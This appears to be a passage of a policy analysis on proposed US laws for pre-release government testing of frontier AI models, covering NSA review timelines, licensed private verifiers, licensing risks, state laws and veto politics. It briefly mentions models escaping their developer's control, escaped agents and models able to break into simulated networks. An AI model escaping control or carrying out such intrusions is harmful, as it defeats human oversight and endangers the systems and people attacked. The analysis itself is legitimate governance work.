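Epoch AI found in 2026 that a leading model stays in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. If Kestrel 2 was the best model on 1 March and Tarn could have released it that day, a rival would typically have overtaken it around 19 April. A full 60-day review would therefore outlast Tarn's lead, while a 30-day review would leave nearly three weeks of it.

The comparison exaggerates the harm somewhat. Tarn's American rivals would have to wait too, so their models might still appear in much the same order. Tarn could also submit Kestrel 2 while still running its own safety tests, so that only part of the 60 days would be extra delay. The bill would need to specify how much Tarn could change the model during the review without having to start again. If even small improvements restarted the review, developers would have a reason to put off fixing weaknesses until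 after release.

Gottheimer replied to the objection about delay when he announced the bill in September. "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation," he said in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He wants the country to deploy AI safely and "win the race the right way". His reply doesn't address how much delay is worth accepting. A better reply is that developers already impose delays of this length on themselves. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for much longer than 60 days, and said in November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

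A delay could also hurt defenders. If giving Kestrel 2 to a browser maker or a hospital group counts as a release, those partners could not start repairing their systems until the NSA finished its review. Under the voluntary order, Tarn could shorten the wait or skip it. A sensible law would let a developer share a model with a few vetted defenders during the review.

### Too few people with clearances

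A review can be both quick and thorough only if the NSA has enough testers. They need to understand language models, know how to write exploits, and hold security clearances so they can use the agency's intelligence about foreign hackers. Few people meet all three requirements. AI companies pay such people well, and the NSA also needs them for its own operations and to protect military networks.

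Gottheimer uses the shortage as an argument for his bill. He said on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about the clearances, because a private firm cannot compare its results with secret intelligence. But the government does not obviously have more capacity, and a bill that gives the NSA more duties does not by itself give it more staff.

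The agencies that act on the results are also short of staff. In the same remarks, Gottheimer asked Congress to check whether CISA had enough people and money to help water systems, hospitals and local governments. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in the 2027 fiscal year, $77 million more than the year before, including over $60 million to fill critical posts. If the NSA learned in March that Kestrel 2 could break into water utilities, several thousand utilities would still need help to fix the vulnerability.

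### China and open-weight models

An American law could delay American developers, but Chinese developers could still publish a model's weights the day they finish training it. If every leading American model came out 60 days later and Chinese developers kept to their schedule, the UK AI Security Institute's estimated lag of four to seven months would shrink to two to five, and defenders would have the better tools for only that long. Chinese releases might also be delayed, however, since some Chinese developers are accused of training on the answers of released American models.

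Customers abroad may also choose a Chinese model because they can rely on getting it. Senators warned in a letter to the administration that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable, according to Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office. They were criticising restrictions imposed without clear rules, as in the Fable 5 case, rather than all testing. Customers could plan around a review with a fixed deadline more easily than a government letter that takes effect the same evening.

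To address competition from China, Gottheimer introduced a second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October with the Republican Nick LaLota. It would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Criminals and private companies that want a cheap model could still use them.

The case for testing before release is strongest for American open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall published weights or add a filter that users cannot remove. If reviewers found a serious danger in such a model, they would often have to recommend against publishing the weights at all, so developers of open models can expect testing to burden them more than it burdens other developers.

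### Secrecy under the NSA

Much of what an NSA review found would be secret. If the agency classified its finding about the water utilities, Tarn could not explain the new filter to customers who complained that it blocked their work. Customers might also think a model had passed when the NSA had only missed its deadline, unless someone published whether the review was finished.

Gottheimer has stressed the need for information sharing and congressional briefings. Briefings would let members ask why the NSA had approved a model or missed a deadline, but the public would learn no more than it does now. The House sent his bill to the Intelligence Committee and to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which does more of its work in public.

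If reviews were mandatory, the NSA would also learn of more flaws in other companies' products, so a rule about reporting the flaws to those companies would matter more than it does under the voluntary scheme.

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the checking to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. The July version sorted developers into three groups, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*:

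- Any developer training a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish information about its models and report incidents.
- Large developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Very large developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also be under continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. About five companies would qualify.

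According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the auditor certifies that a company follows its own framework, while the verifier assesses whether following the framework would reduce catastrophic risk enough. The White House accord of September calls only for something like the audit.

The verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a federal or state attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. The article defends private verifiers on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Testers would have to develop methods quickly and rebuild them as models improved, and small specialist groups such as METR already do some of the strongest work.

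That defence is a better argument for using private experts than for leaving control in private hands. METR and Transluce found things about OpenAI's agents that the company had not published, but they had only the access they could negotiate. A government agency with a legal right of access could hire the same groups. Licensed verifiers would also depend on their clients, as the accord's auditors do. With only about five very large developers to serve, they could hardly afford to lose one.

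The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that the main requirements in OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The objection applies to all four proposals, but less to hacking than to most other dangers, because testers can already measure hacking. But nobody can yet reliably use a test result to decide whether to release or withhold a model.

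### A licence and its political uses

Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system. Developers would need approval before releasing a model, while the other bills would mostly let them release it unless officials object.

The main danger is that officials could use the licence against a company they dislike. If Anthropic had needed a licence during its dispute with the Pentagon, an official could have delayed the application for months and blamed technical questions. Gottheimer's bill limits this abuse by letting a developer release its model once the deadline has passed. But officials could still recommend changes so expensive that they amount to a refusal.

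Schiff and other senators had asked for a public framework in August. They argued that only a statute could provide a rigorous and predictable process, and that clear standards "will strengthen, not weaken, national security" (the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). A legal standard would partly address the worry about politics, because a rejected developer could cite it in court. Anthropic had no such standard to cite when the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June.

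Other drafts would involve a judge earlier. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). Anthropic's own draft bill goes furthest. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend it. The model would also have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

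Under that draft, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have shut down Fable 5 by letter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. The criticism is fair because officials would have to prove a specific, near-term disaster, and capability tests rarely provide that proof. A model that can break into 30 per cent of simulated networks is clearly dangerous if misused, but officials could not use that result to show a judge when or where an attack would happen.

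On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that sounds stricter. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent tests with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would address a danger of internal use, which a review tied to public release largely misses.

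### If the rules start late

Laws often give a new regulator time to hire staff, define the covered models and write its tests before the duties begin. Suppose the SAFE AI Act passed with an 18-month wait for most of its requirements. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a model could complete a one-hour task when the law was signed, its successors could complete tasks of about 14 hours by the time those requirements applied.

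This extrapolates from past results, and the pace could change. The institute earlier estimated a doubling every eight months, which would mean growth of a little under fivefold over 18 months.

Growth would be only about one and a half times over the 90 days in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. But a department that had never run such a programme might complete little more than the administrative setup in that time. Congress could avoid part of this dilemma by starting different duties at different times. Developers can report an escaped agent or hand over existing test results almost at once, because neither requires a new method of measurement. Congress could delay the power to refuse release until the regulator had tests it trusted.

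### What the states already require

Three states have passed frontier safety laws while Congress debates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. None of these requirements makes a developer wait for an official test of a model's hacking ability.

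California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

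Most leading American developers have their main offices or important operations in California, which gives state officials an advantage. But those officials cannot use the NSA's intelligence or give testers federal clearances, so a state review would rely mainly on unclassified tests. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

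Until the autumn, members of Congress who wanted federal rules often offered to override state laws in return. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported. The argument for overriding state laws is that a company cannot easily build one model to suit fifty sets of rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that the June draft the FRONTIER Act grew out of was the best federal framework so far, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

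Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, making those rules a minimum. The SAFE and MONITOR bills take the same approach. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Developers would lose the single national standard that attracted many of them to federal regulation, and some may now lobby harder against it.

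### Votes and the President's veto

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI bill ready for a House vote in December. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

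Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. A testing bill would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Some are plausible supporters, since Hawley has a testing bill of his own. The Republican leader, John Thune, told reporters in September that Congress could put guardrails on the most serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race. He was discussing a bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products.

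That effort produced no bill before the elections. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee and its likely next chair, published her own plan in October. Under her plan, NIST would write standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and government and independent experts would test those models continuously. Developers could release a covered model only after independent audits confirmed that they had met the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

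The White House is the larger obstacle. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new AI rules. He prefers the self-policing of the September accord. The legislative plan the White House sent to Congress in March dealt with other matters, such as protecting children, limiting electricity costs and preventing censorship.

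In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. If all Democrats voted to override, they would still need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks it would be hard to win those votes at the current level of concern without weakening a bill until it was not especially useful.

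Smaller measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for incident reporting to Congress, whistleblower protection and perhaps shutdown mechanisms like those in the AI Kill Switch Act. Members could also attach a testing requirement to a bill that the President needs, such as the yearly defence bill. Both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to that bill in November. An NSA review would fit in it more easily than a new licensing office in the Commerce Department, because the NSA is already part of the Defense Department. Gottheimer has said that the new Congress will not be able to "boil the ocean on day one" and should begin with national security and critical infrastructure.
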